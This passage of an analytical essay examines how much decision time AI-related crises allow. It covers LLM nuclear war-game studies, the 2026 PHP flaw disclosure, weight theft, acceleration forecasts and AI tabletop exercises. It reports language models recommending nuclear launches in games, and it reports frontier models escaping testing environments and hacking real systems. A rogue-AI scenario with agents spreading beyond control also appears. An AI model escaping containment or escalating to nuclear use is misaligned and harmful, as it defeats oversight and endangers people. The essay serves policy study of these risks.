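The rest of the gap presumably comes from the way a game builds up threats, losses and grudges.

Jensen and colleagues also added sentences saying that the state's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible. GPT-5.2 then chose nuclear threats or nuclear use only 4.2 percentage points more often. This is some evidence that wording does not fully explain its behaviour in Payne's games, although the added sentences did not promise survival to whoever struck first. When a model answered the same escalation question five times in an unchanged scenario, it gave the same answer every time in only 43 percent of cases, so a pattern in a few games could look quite different if they were replayed.

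In other tests, small changes to a prompt had large effects. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country whose rival had only conventional forces, so the country could destroy the rival without risking retaliation. In the scenario where the country was already winning comfortably, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 percent of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese one. When Touchent kept the same scenario but added an instruction to the English prompt to reason only in English, the model recommended a launch in 93 percent of runs.

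GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93 percent of Touchent's runs in each of his four languages, even when it was winning. Every decision came in a stated final round, so the experiment cannot show what a deadline adds. But the results complicate Payne's suggestion that GPT-5.2's training makes it restrained until it faces certain defeat, because it launched without facing defeat when it had orders to win and nothing to fear from the other side.

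Later models may behave differently. Affonso found that cooperation among OpenAI's smaller models fell from 50 percent to 1.5 percent over successive versions, while Google's became much more cooperative. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that nobody should base plans or crisis policy on war games played by language models without an auditable case that doing so is safe. For now, Matlin argues, the games are best used to find faults in the models.

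Comparisons with people are scarcer. Payne had no human players. Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers, but they cite a US-China war game in which Max Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts. That game had no nuclear options. The prisoner's dilemma results suggest that many people would also change their behaviour on a known last turn, but only a game with human players could begin to show whether officials would go as far as GPT-5.2 did.

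## AI events that leave hours or days to decide

The deadlines in Payne's games limited the number of turns, but in a real AI emergency they would limit the time officials have to decide. That time would probably be short, for three main reasons. Automated systems can act faster than anyone can follow. Some discoveries, such as a serious software flaw, need a response before word of them spreads. And a government may fear that a rival's lead in AI will soon be impossible to reverse.

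### Systems that act faster than people

Financial markets have had this problem for years. On 6 May 2010, a widely traded American futures contract fell about 5 percent in under five minutes as automated traders sold to one another. According to the joint report by the two US market regulators, the exchange's software then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover after trading resumed. Five seconds is too short for a person to work out what is happening. The pause helped because the exchange had written the rule beforehand and could impose it on every trader at once.

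Two countries with automated cyber defences that can strike back would have no higher authority, like a stock exchange, that could halt both systems. If each system answered the other within two seconds, they could make 150 moves while officials held a five-minute phone call. Either government could require a person to approve each move, but it would worry that the other side would exploit the delay. People would therefore make the important decisions in advance, when they settle what the software may do on its own. This is an extreme version of Hermann's reflexive situation, because nobody can alter the plan at the last minute.

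The example probably exaggerates the speed of most cyber operations. An attacker usually has to find a way into a network and explore it before doing serious damage, which can take weeks. But AI is shortening some of this work, as the PHP emergency of October 2026 showed.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs an estimated 70 percent of websites. Two flaws in it could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) traces one of them to 2024, when a developer noticed the first signs while fixing something else. At the time, nobody knew how to turn it into an attack. Every repair the security team considered had serious drawbacks, and the team made decisions by consensus, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation now calls this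 "a structural failure". It closely resembles Hermann's "inertia" situation, in which people discuss an unexpected but apparently minor problem without reaching a decision.

The threat looked minor until 11 August 2026, when a researcher at the security firm Calif, which was auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme, reported a working attack. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying flaw that day. The developers then had to prepare the fix in secret. Barnes (2026) explains in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* that the PHP project publishes only source code. Most users get PHP from other suppliers, who needed time to package the fix. Krazit (2026) reports in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that secrecy mattered more than usual because AI models can quickly produce attacks on newly discovered flaws.

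The timing of the leak described below comes mainly from *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026), and the reports of attacks from *PHP2Shell in the wild* (OffSeq, 2026) and statements collected in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026).

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI report the flaw, and repairing it becomes the Foundation's top security priority |
| 16 October | Chainguard, a software supplier, hears that something is coming in PHP and finds the flaw itself that night |
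| 17 October | One of Amazon's decoy servers records an attempted attack, which Amazon makes public only after the fix |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' identification numbers circulate online, and the Foundation moves the release from 22 to 21 October |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif mistakenly publishes a video of its attack |
| 20 October, 21:57 | OffSeq's decoy servers receive a request that looks like an attack |
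| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard publishes repaired software early |
| 21 October, 14:00 | The PHP project releases the fixes |
| 25 October | The security firm Dream finds traces of a campaign that took over 25 servers |
| By 26 October | Researchers confirm a successful attack on a decoy server |

The Foundation's developers had 71 days between the August report and the release, while website operators who had not been told about the flaw in advance had 23 hours between the leak and the official fix. For nearly 17 of those hours they had nothing to install, and after that they had only Chainguard's early version. Even after the release, operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP and where to get the repaired version, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). In Hermann's terms, the flaw created a deliberative situation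 for the developers, who had time, warning and a plan, and a crisis for the operators, who had none of these.

Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that companies and governments reacted by taking hundreds of websites offline on 21 October. This gave them time to install the fix without rushing, since attackers can't reach a site that is offline.

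Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the industry overreacted. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports that attempted attacks became widespread soon after the fixes came out. But few seem to have succeeded. After the first confirmed success, SC Media UK published *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. One explanation Tsai collected is that an attack has to reach the same "slot" on a server more than once, which is hard on a busy site because other visitors' requests keep disturbing the order. Some attackers still managed it, and Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reports 24 compromised firewalls, apparently from the campaign that Dream found.

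The small number of break-ins doesn't show whether going offline was a good decision, partly because some sites escaped attack by being offline. Operators also had to choose before they knew how well the attack worked. If a break-in does 200 times as much harm as a day offline, going offline for the day is worthwhile whenever it lowers the chance of a break-in by more than 0.5 percentage points. That ratio differs between sites, so a bank could reasonably have gone offline while a hobbyist's blog stayed up.

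Extra hours would not have helped everyone. Greig cites an estimate by the security group Cisco Talos that about half of vulnerable PHP systems might never be fixed. Many of them run versions the PHP project no longer supports.

### Who shortened the deadline

Chainguard released its repaired software more than six hours before the agreed time. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, gave three reasons (Barnes, 2026, *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*). He said that the flaw had been easy to find, since Chainguard had needed only its own tools and an AI model with a basic prompt, and that much of the news was already public. He also believed that other companies had confirmed attacks.

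Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, replied that they had seen only probing and attempted attacks. Amazon's records partly support both men. Several attackers seem to have been active in the hours before Chainguard's release, but Amazon could not tell whether their attempts would have worked on real systems. Barnes thinks Lorenc was wrong either way, because somebody is always probing and the full release was only hours away.

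Chainguard's release protected anyone who installed its software, but it also let attackers study the fix and work backwards to the flaw while everyone else waited. Volker Dusch, who worked on the fixes, told Barnes that this can now be done much faster than before. The release resembled mobilisation in 1914 in that a step one party took for safety left the others less time.

It was also the kind of thing that was likely to happen. Close to 100 suppliers were keeping the secret. If each of 100 suppliers had an independent 1 percent chance of releasing early, the chance that at least one would do so is

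*1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent*

The original leak came from a forum user who did not know about the restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. The Foundation could have kept the secret longer by telling fewer suppliers, but then more users would have had no fix ready on the day.

### Stolen model weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. While a theft is in progress, the company can still cut the connection. Once the copy is complete, the company faces a different decision, because it cannot patch the stolen model the way programmers patch software.

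The time needed to copy a stolen model depends on the model's size and the speed of the connection. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 8 trillion bits. At a billion bits a second, copying it takes 8,000 seconds, or a little over two hours. If the company limits outgoing data to 10 million bits a second, copying takes about nine days. By setting such a limit before any theft, the company can give its security staff days rather than hours to respond, though a thief who carries the data out on a disk avoids the limit. Every hour the theft goes undetected leaves the staff an hour less to respond.

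### The model withdrawal of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned nineteen days later, on 1 July, as Lawfare recounted that October in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. An executive order of the same month called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before their release. The framework was meant to find problems before anyone depended on a model, whereas the withdrawal affected models already released. Customers who had built those models into their work were probably the most surprised, as website operators were in October.

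Officials chose the date of 12 June themselves, with no deadline like the one an incoming missile imposes. How much longer they could have deliberated depended on how much harm they expected from another day of access. The models' return within three weeks could mean that the order was hasty, or that officials stopped access first to gain time to examine the problem, much as website operators did. But an order that officials can reverse in nineteen days is much safer to decide quickly than a nuclear launch.

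### Fear of a rival's lead

A rival laboratory's small lead might soon become a large one, because AI already does part of the work of AI research and better models could speed up the development of their successors. Suppose a laboratory with a six-month lead begins to work five times faster while its rival continues at the ordinary pace. Six months later the leader has made 30 months of ordinary progress and the rival six, so the lead has grown to 30 months. At that speed, a dangerous capability that officials expected in a year would arrive in about ten weeks.

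In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought published estimates of how fast AI would progress once it could do all of this research. They gave about a 60 percent chance that more than three years of progress would then happen in less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that more than ten years of progress would. They called these figures guesses.

One objection is that research also needs experiments, which take time on a limited supply of chips. If a quarter of the work cannot go any faster and AI speeds up the rest by a factor of *k*, the overall speed-up is

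*1 ÷ (0.25 + 0.75/k)*

With *k* = 10, research goes about three times faster, and no value of *k* makes it more than four times faster. People who expect a rapid take-off can answer that AI would also design better experiments and so need fewer of them. Sceptics can add that each improvement may be harder to find than the last. A rival might also copy the leader's methods, and a better model gives a country no military advantage until someone puts it to use.

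Even on fast estimates of AI acceleration, officials would have weeks or months to decide, which is more like the Berlin crisis of 1961 than a missile warning. They might have less time if a company noticed the acceleration and kept quiet. The greater danger is probably that a leader who thinks time is on the enemy's side, as Conrad did before 1914, will act early. Governments can then face a deadline because each doubts that the other will wait.

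### Which deadlines people can move

A president who receives a missile warning may have six minutes or less to decide. Of the AI events considered here, only the fastest exchanges between automated systems would leave people less time.

| Event | What sets the deadline | Approximate time | Who could extend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile warning | Flight time, and a policy of launching before the missiles land | Minutes | The government that would launch |
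| Clash of automated systems | The speed of the software and what it may do alone | Seconds | An exchange, for traders; both sides together, for states |
| Theft of model weights | The size of the model and the speed of the connection | Hours to days | The company, but only beforehand |
| PHP flaws | How soon attackers learn enough to use them | 71 days for developers, about a day for operators | Everyone in the secret; operators, by going offline |
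| Model withdrawal | A government order | Whatever officials allow | The same officials |
| A rival's lead | The pace of research, and each side's beliefs about the other | Weeks to years | The rivals, if they can trust each other to wait |

Of these deadlines, physics sets only the missile's flight time and, more loosely, the time it takes to copy the weights. Even then, people decide whether to launch their own missiles before the incoming ones land and how fast data may leave the building. The other deadlines depend on what people do, but some are still hard to move. A single company can slow its outgoing data and a single department can postpone its own order, but keeping the PHP flaws secret until 22 October would have required the cooperation of close to 100 suppliers and a forum user who had never heard of the agreement.

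## AI developments that are slow and ambiguous

An official who learns that thieves are copying a model's weights knows there is a decision to make. The most important AI dangers may instead build up over months while experts dispute the evidence, and there may never be a day when anybody has to choose. AI's rapid progress at coding gave governments no deadline. According to *Policy on the AI Exponential* by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, AI models took only four years to go from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

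### Significant changes that are not crises

Besides his definition based on threat, time and surprise, Hermann gave another for researchers who study the international system as a whole. In it, a crisis is a situation that abruptly changes a feature the system depends on, such as the superpowers' ability to deter each other. He added that "not all significant changes are crises". A gradual shift in the exchange rate between countries could eventually affect the system profoundly, even though little changes at any one time.

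A slow AI development falls outside both definitions, because it involves no abrupt change and no deadline. Hermann thought people might make decisions differently in the situations he excluded, but he did not consider those situations unimportant.

Researchers have measured one such development. In autumn 2026 the nonprofit METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). If the pace doubled smoothly over twelve months, the increase each month was

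*2^(1/12) − 1 ≈ 6 percent*

An official who planned to raise the alarm if the pace rose by 20 percent in a month would never have done so. One who compared each month with the same starting date would have seen a 50 percent increase after about seven months. Choosing the baseline in advance therefore matters a lot when no single month looks unusual.

People can disagree about what even a clear measurement means. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how METR's report led many people to revise their forecasts. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, thought AI systems might take over within six to twelve months, while many others remained sceptical. A sceptic can accept METR's estimate and still doubt that faster progress on well-specified tasks will carry over to work with vaguer goals.

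### Three responses to the same report

If officials thought they had months to deal with such a report, their response would depend on how serious and how unexpected it seemed. In Hermann's situational cube, a serious surprise is an innovative situation, a serious but expected development is a deliberative situation, and a minor surprise is an inertia situation.

Hermann expected innovative situations to prompt a wide search for ideas, which is the response to hope for. He thought people whose proposals had failed to win support in normal times would see such a situation as their chance. Someone with a worked-out plan for slowing AI research might finally get people to consider it.

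Governments can deliberate for a long time even when everyone agrees that the matter is serious. In August 1949 the Soviet Union exploded its first nuclear device, which American officials had not expected until 1952 or 1953. A Communist government then took power in China. Officials responded with NSC-68, a strategy paper that recommended large increases in military spending. The Truman administration argued about it through the spring of 1950 and stopped only when North Korea attacked the South.

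Inertia is the category in Hermann's cube that best fits the worry about slow AI dangers. In an inertia situation, nobody has prepared for the news, and no agency sees it as important to its own plans. Offices discuss it but none commits itself, and the few people with the authority to act have more urgent work. One of Hermann's examples was de Gaulle's withdrawal of the French Mediterranean fleet from NATO in 1959, which annoyed American officials but did not seem to require an immediate decision. The withdrawal was probably harmless, but the cube classifies situations by how officials perceive them, so a very dangerous development can still count as low-threat. The PHP flaw was there for about two years before researchers showed how to attack it.

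Persuading officials that AI poses a high threat may not change how they make decisions. In Hermann's experiment, players who faced a high threat but had time and warning made decisions much as they did when the threat was low. A government that takes AI seriously may therefore stick to its normal procedures if it saw the danger coming and thinks it has time.

### How a crisis creeps

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020) calls this kind of danger a creeping crisis, defined as a threat to widely shared values or life-sustaining systems that develops over time and space. Smaller events foreshadow it, people pay it varying amounts of attention, and the authorities do too little about it.

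Boin and colleagues give antibiotic resistance as one example. Doctors prescribe too many antibiotics, and some bacteria gradually become resistant. The danger appears as scattered problems, such as resistant infections in particular hospitals. A hospital may bring its own outbreak under control, but the overprescribing continues. They think that dealing with a symptom can make things worse, because people stop paying attention while the underlying threat grows.

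They also explain why authorities can leave such a threat alone for years. Governments have specialists who manage known risks and others who respond to emergencies, but a creeping crisis falls between the two, as Boin and Lodge (2019) had already warned in *The Twilight Zone between crisis and risk management*. A politician who publicly recognises the problem also becomes responsible for it, and may prefer to hope that it will not become an emergency until he has left office. Finally, many people value what causes the threat, such as cheap antibiotics.

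All of this could apply to AI. In the summer of 2026, models from several leading companies escaped from internal testing environments and in some cases hacked into real systems, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). A company can repair its testing environment after each escape without deciding whether to train models capable of escaping. Jackson (2026) suggests in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that damaging AI incidents may become persistent. People could then get used to them, and no single incident would stand out enough to force a decision.

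The definition covers threats that nobody notices as well as threats that everybody can see but nobody deals with. Better monitoring would help with the first kind, but the second kind needs somebody with the authority to act. By late 2026, AI was mostly a threat that people could see. That July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development. They wrote that society might need "the option to buy time", but that competition discouraged any one company or country from slowing down alone. The public argument is therefore closer to the debate over NSC-68 than to inertia. Inertia better describes what may happen to an awkward technical finding that no government office considers its responsibility.

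The concept is also easier to apply in hindsight. Boin and colleagues accept that many problems go away by themselves and that a government that intervenes too early can lose the public's trust. We remember the neglected threats that became disasters, so we cannot use a list of them to estimate how often neglect turns out badly.

### The clocks in AI exercises

Organisers of AI exercises have to fit these months of slow development into an afternoon. *Intelligence Rising*, a game about an AI race, was developed with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. It has four to twelve players and lasts about four hours. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that there are usually four teams, which represent AI companies and governments such as the United States and China. The game's developers report that governments in the game sometimes take military action when they think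 they are falling behind, to stop the leader from deploying a radically transformative AI, and that this is a growing concern.

Military action at that stage comes late, since the governments could have tried to agree on limits earlier. But the game's short timetable may contribute to the delay. Real diplomats can spend months working out whether a rival would accept a limit, while players have only a few hours for the whole race. The RAND games about European crises escalated quickly partly because players had few chances to find out what the other side wanted.

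The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, runs a longer tabletop exercise based on its *AI 2027* scenario. A participant quoted in *thoughts on ai safety megagame design* said it lasted more than six hours. The participant wanted the simulation to respond accurately to players' creative strategies, but said the game master only had time for quick, improvised judgments.

*AI Endgame Simulation Game (ai-2027 Tabletop Exercise)* describes a local group's version, organised by Parzival, in which play starts in May 2027 and a month passes every ten minutes. A day therefore lasts 20 seconds, about twice as long as in the usual Inter-Nation Simulation. Two weeks of safety testing would take less than five minutes, and players could not spend a week puzzling over an ambiguous report. Because the slow build-up becomes a series of urgent turns, the players' experience is quite unlike what officials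 would face.

RAND's Day After AGI exercises concern artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. In these exercises, the crises develop more slowly. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations. Each Day After exercise takes two hours and has two turns. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the Robot Insurgency scenario, in which players act as the president's senior national security advisers. The scenario opens with a massive cyberattack from an unknown source. About a week later in game time, players learn that AI agents beyond anyone's control are responsible and are spreading through the world's computer networks.

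The players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Many thought a rogue AI might already have spread too far for an effective response. They wanted secure communications, backup systems and a detailed plan, so the important decisions were in effect ones the government had failed to make before the first turn.

The Two Moonshots scenario is more ambiguous. In a companion report, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), also in *Infinite Potential*, describe six runs that opened with intelligence about a Chinese programme to spend $200 billion and reach AGI within twelve months. In the second turn, an American company asked for government support after passing a test that it claimed amounted to AGI. Players had to judge whether either claim was credible. They all had the same facts, but how much time they thought they had, and so whether they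 saw the situation as a crisis, depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought the first country to reach it would have a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing normal government procedures.

### Who calls the meeting

Each of these RAND exercises begins after somebody has called a meeting. The organisers describe every scenario as "an acute crisis", and even Two Moonshots begins with senior people in a room discussing AI. If the main danger is that nobody will think the evidence important enough to call a meeting, the exercises start too late to examine it.

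Smith and colleagues build their exercises around a crisis because they think the effects of AGI are too uncertain for the government to deal with mainly in advance, so policy is more likely to "evolve through crises and specific incidents that demand a response". They want to find out which plans and capabilities officials would need then. This is a sensible use of two hours, and the players' wish for earlier preparation is a useful result. But the exercises cannot test whether policy will develop through crises, because the organisers always supply one.

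A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. The chance of a good response is

*chance that someone notices × chance that they get a meeting × chance that the meeting decides well*

Suppose, for illustration, that these three probabilities are 90, 30 and 70 percent, so their product is about 19 percent. If exercises raise the chance of a good decision in the meeting from 70 to 90 percent, the product rises to 24 percent. If the government instead makes a meeting twice as likely, it rises to 38 percent. An exercise that begins in the meeting can provide evidence only about the third probability.

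Organisers could test the earlier steps by giving players ordinary government jobs and a crowded agenda. Over several weeks, each player would receive short reports, a few of them describing a gradual change in AI. The organisers would record whether and when anyone asked for a meeting. They would also need runs in which the reported AI change was harmless, to count false alarms. They would have to disguise the exercise's purpose, much as the Hermanns disguised July 1914, since people who sign up for an AI exercise will be looking for an AI problem.

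### Making time on purpose

In late November 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI companies should slow down but not stop. He announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining (the first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment work and the security of the model's weights. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

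Anthropic acted on a gradual danger without waiting for an emergency, which is a partial counterexample to the worry about inertia. But Anthropic controls its own training schedule, so it was clear who had to decide. No government office was as clearly responsible for the pace of AI. Amodei suggested that Congress could let a federal centre decide when a pause was warranted, which would make that centre responsible.

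*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities teams to safety work. Six weeks of work by 100 people is about eleven and a half person-years. Extra time helped Kennedy because he used it to look for other options. The staff transfer is better evidence that Anthropic means to use its extra time than the January date is.

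As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to research how to make future models more capable. Amodei proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. The wait gives people a set time to ask whether to continue, which a gradual process otherwise lacks. Its weakness is that the research goes ahead after the wait unless somebody objects.

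Some people doubted that the measures were significant. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just reached a natural gap between training runs. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) thought the 14-day wait hopelessly short. He assumes six more generations of models, so the waits would total only 84 days.

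The delay in AI progress could be even shorter, because researchers keep using the previous model while they wait. If that model makes research 80 percent as fast as the new one would, a 14-day wait costs

*14 × (1 − 0.8) = 2.8 days*

of progress, and six such waits cost about 17 days. The AI Futures Project used a much more detailed model of AI progress, in which the waits apply throughout the period when AI is speeding up its own development. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports its estimates, and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence:

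| Measure | AI fully automates AI research | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later, for a 60-day wait |
| Source | Lifland | Lifland | Gould and Bostock |

The two sets of figures agree reasonably well, but they are not independent, and Lifland stresses the uncertainty in his. He estimates that the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

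Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, because a delay can give a company more decision time without giving anyone else much. Anthropic's security staff would get about six more weeks to prepare before the new weights exist and can be stolen, while a government that wants rules in place before dangerous capabilities arrive would gain two or three days.

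Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how much time safety requires. Lifland thinks it will take many years of slower progress to make the risk very small, and that slowing down for that long would require an agreement with China. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible to make that agreement easier to negotiate. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. If Lifland is right, even the 90-day wait is far too short.

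### Slow, then sudden

Someone who expects AI crises to be fast can reply that a slow build-up often ends in a sudden crisis. Conrad had watched Austria-Hungary's chances in a war decline for years before 1914, but once his government sent its ultimatum, the great powers had only nine days. Hermann used the same case to show how a sudden crisis can start a long transformation of the international system. The argument over NSC-68 also ended suddenly, when the Korean War began. Boin and colleagues expect some crises to creep, then accelerate and erupt, and then fade slowly.

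AI could follow this pattern. Models might get slightly better at hacking every month until one causes a serious attack, and officials who had months to prepare would then have hours to respond. Players in the Robot Insurgency exercise saw only those last hours, but the preparations they wished for would have had to be made during the slow period beforehand. Both descriptions of AI danger may therefore apply to the same events at different times.

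The slow period offers more options, but it is also when people are least sure that they need any. Suppose an early response costs 3 and would prevent 80 of the harm if a crisis came. It is worth making if the chance of a crisis is above

*3 ÷ 80 = 3.75 percent*

An official who puts the chance at 5 percent should act, and one who puts it at 3 percent should wait. Reasonable people can easily reach either estimate when the evidence is disputed. A crisis would settle the disagreement, but by then the easier response may no longer be available.
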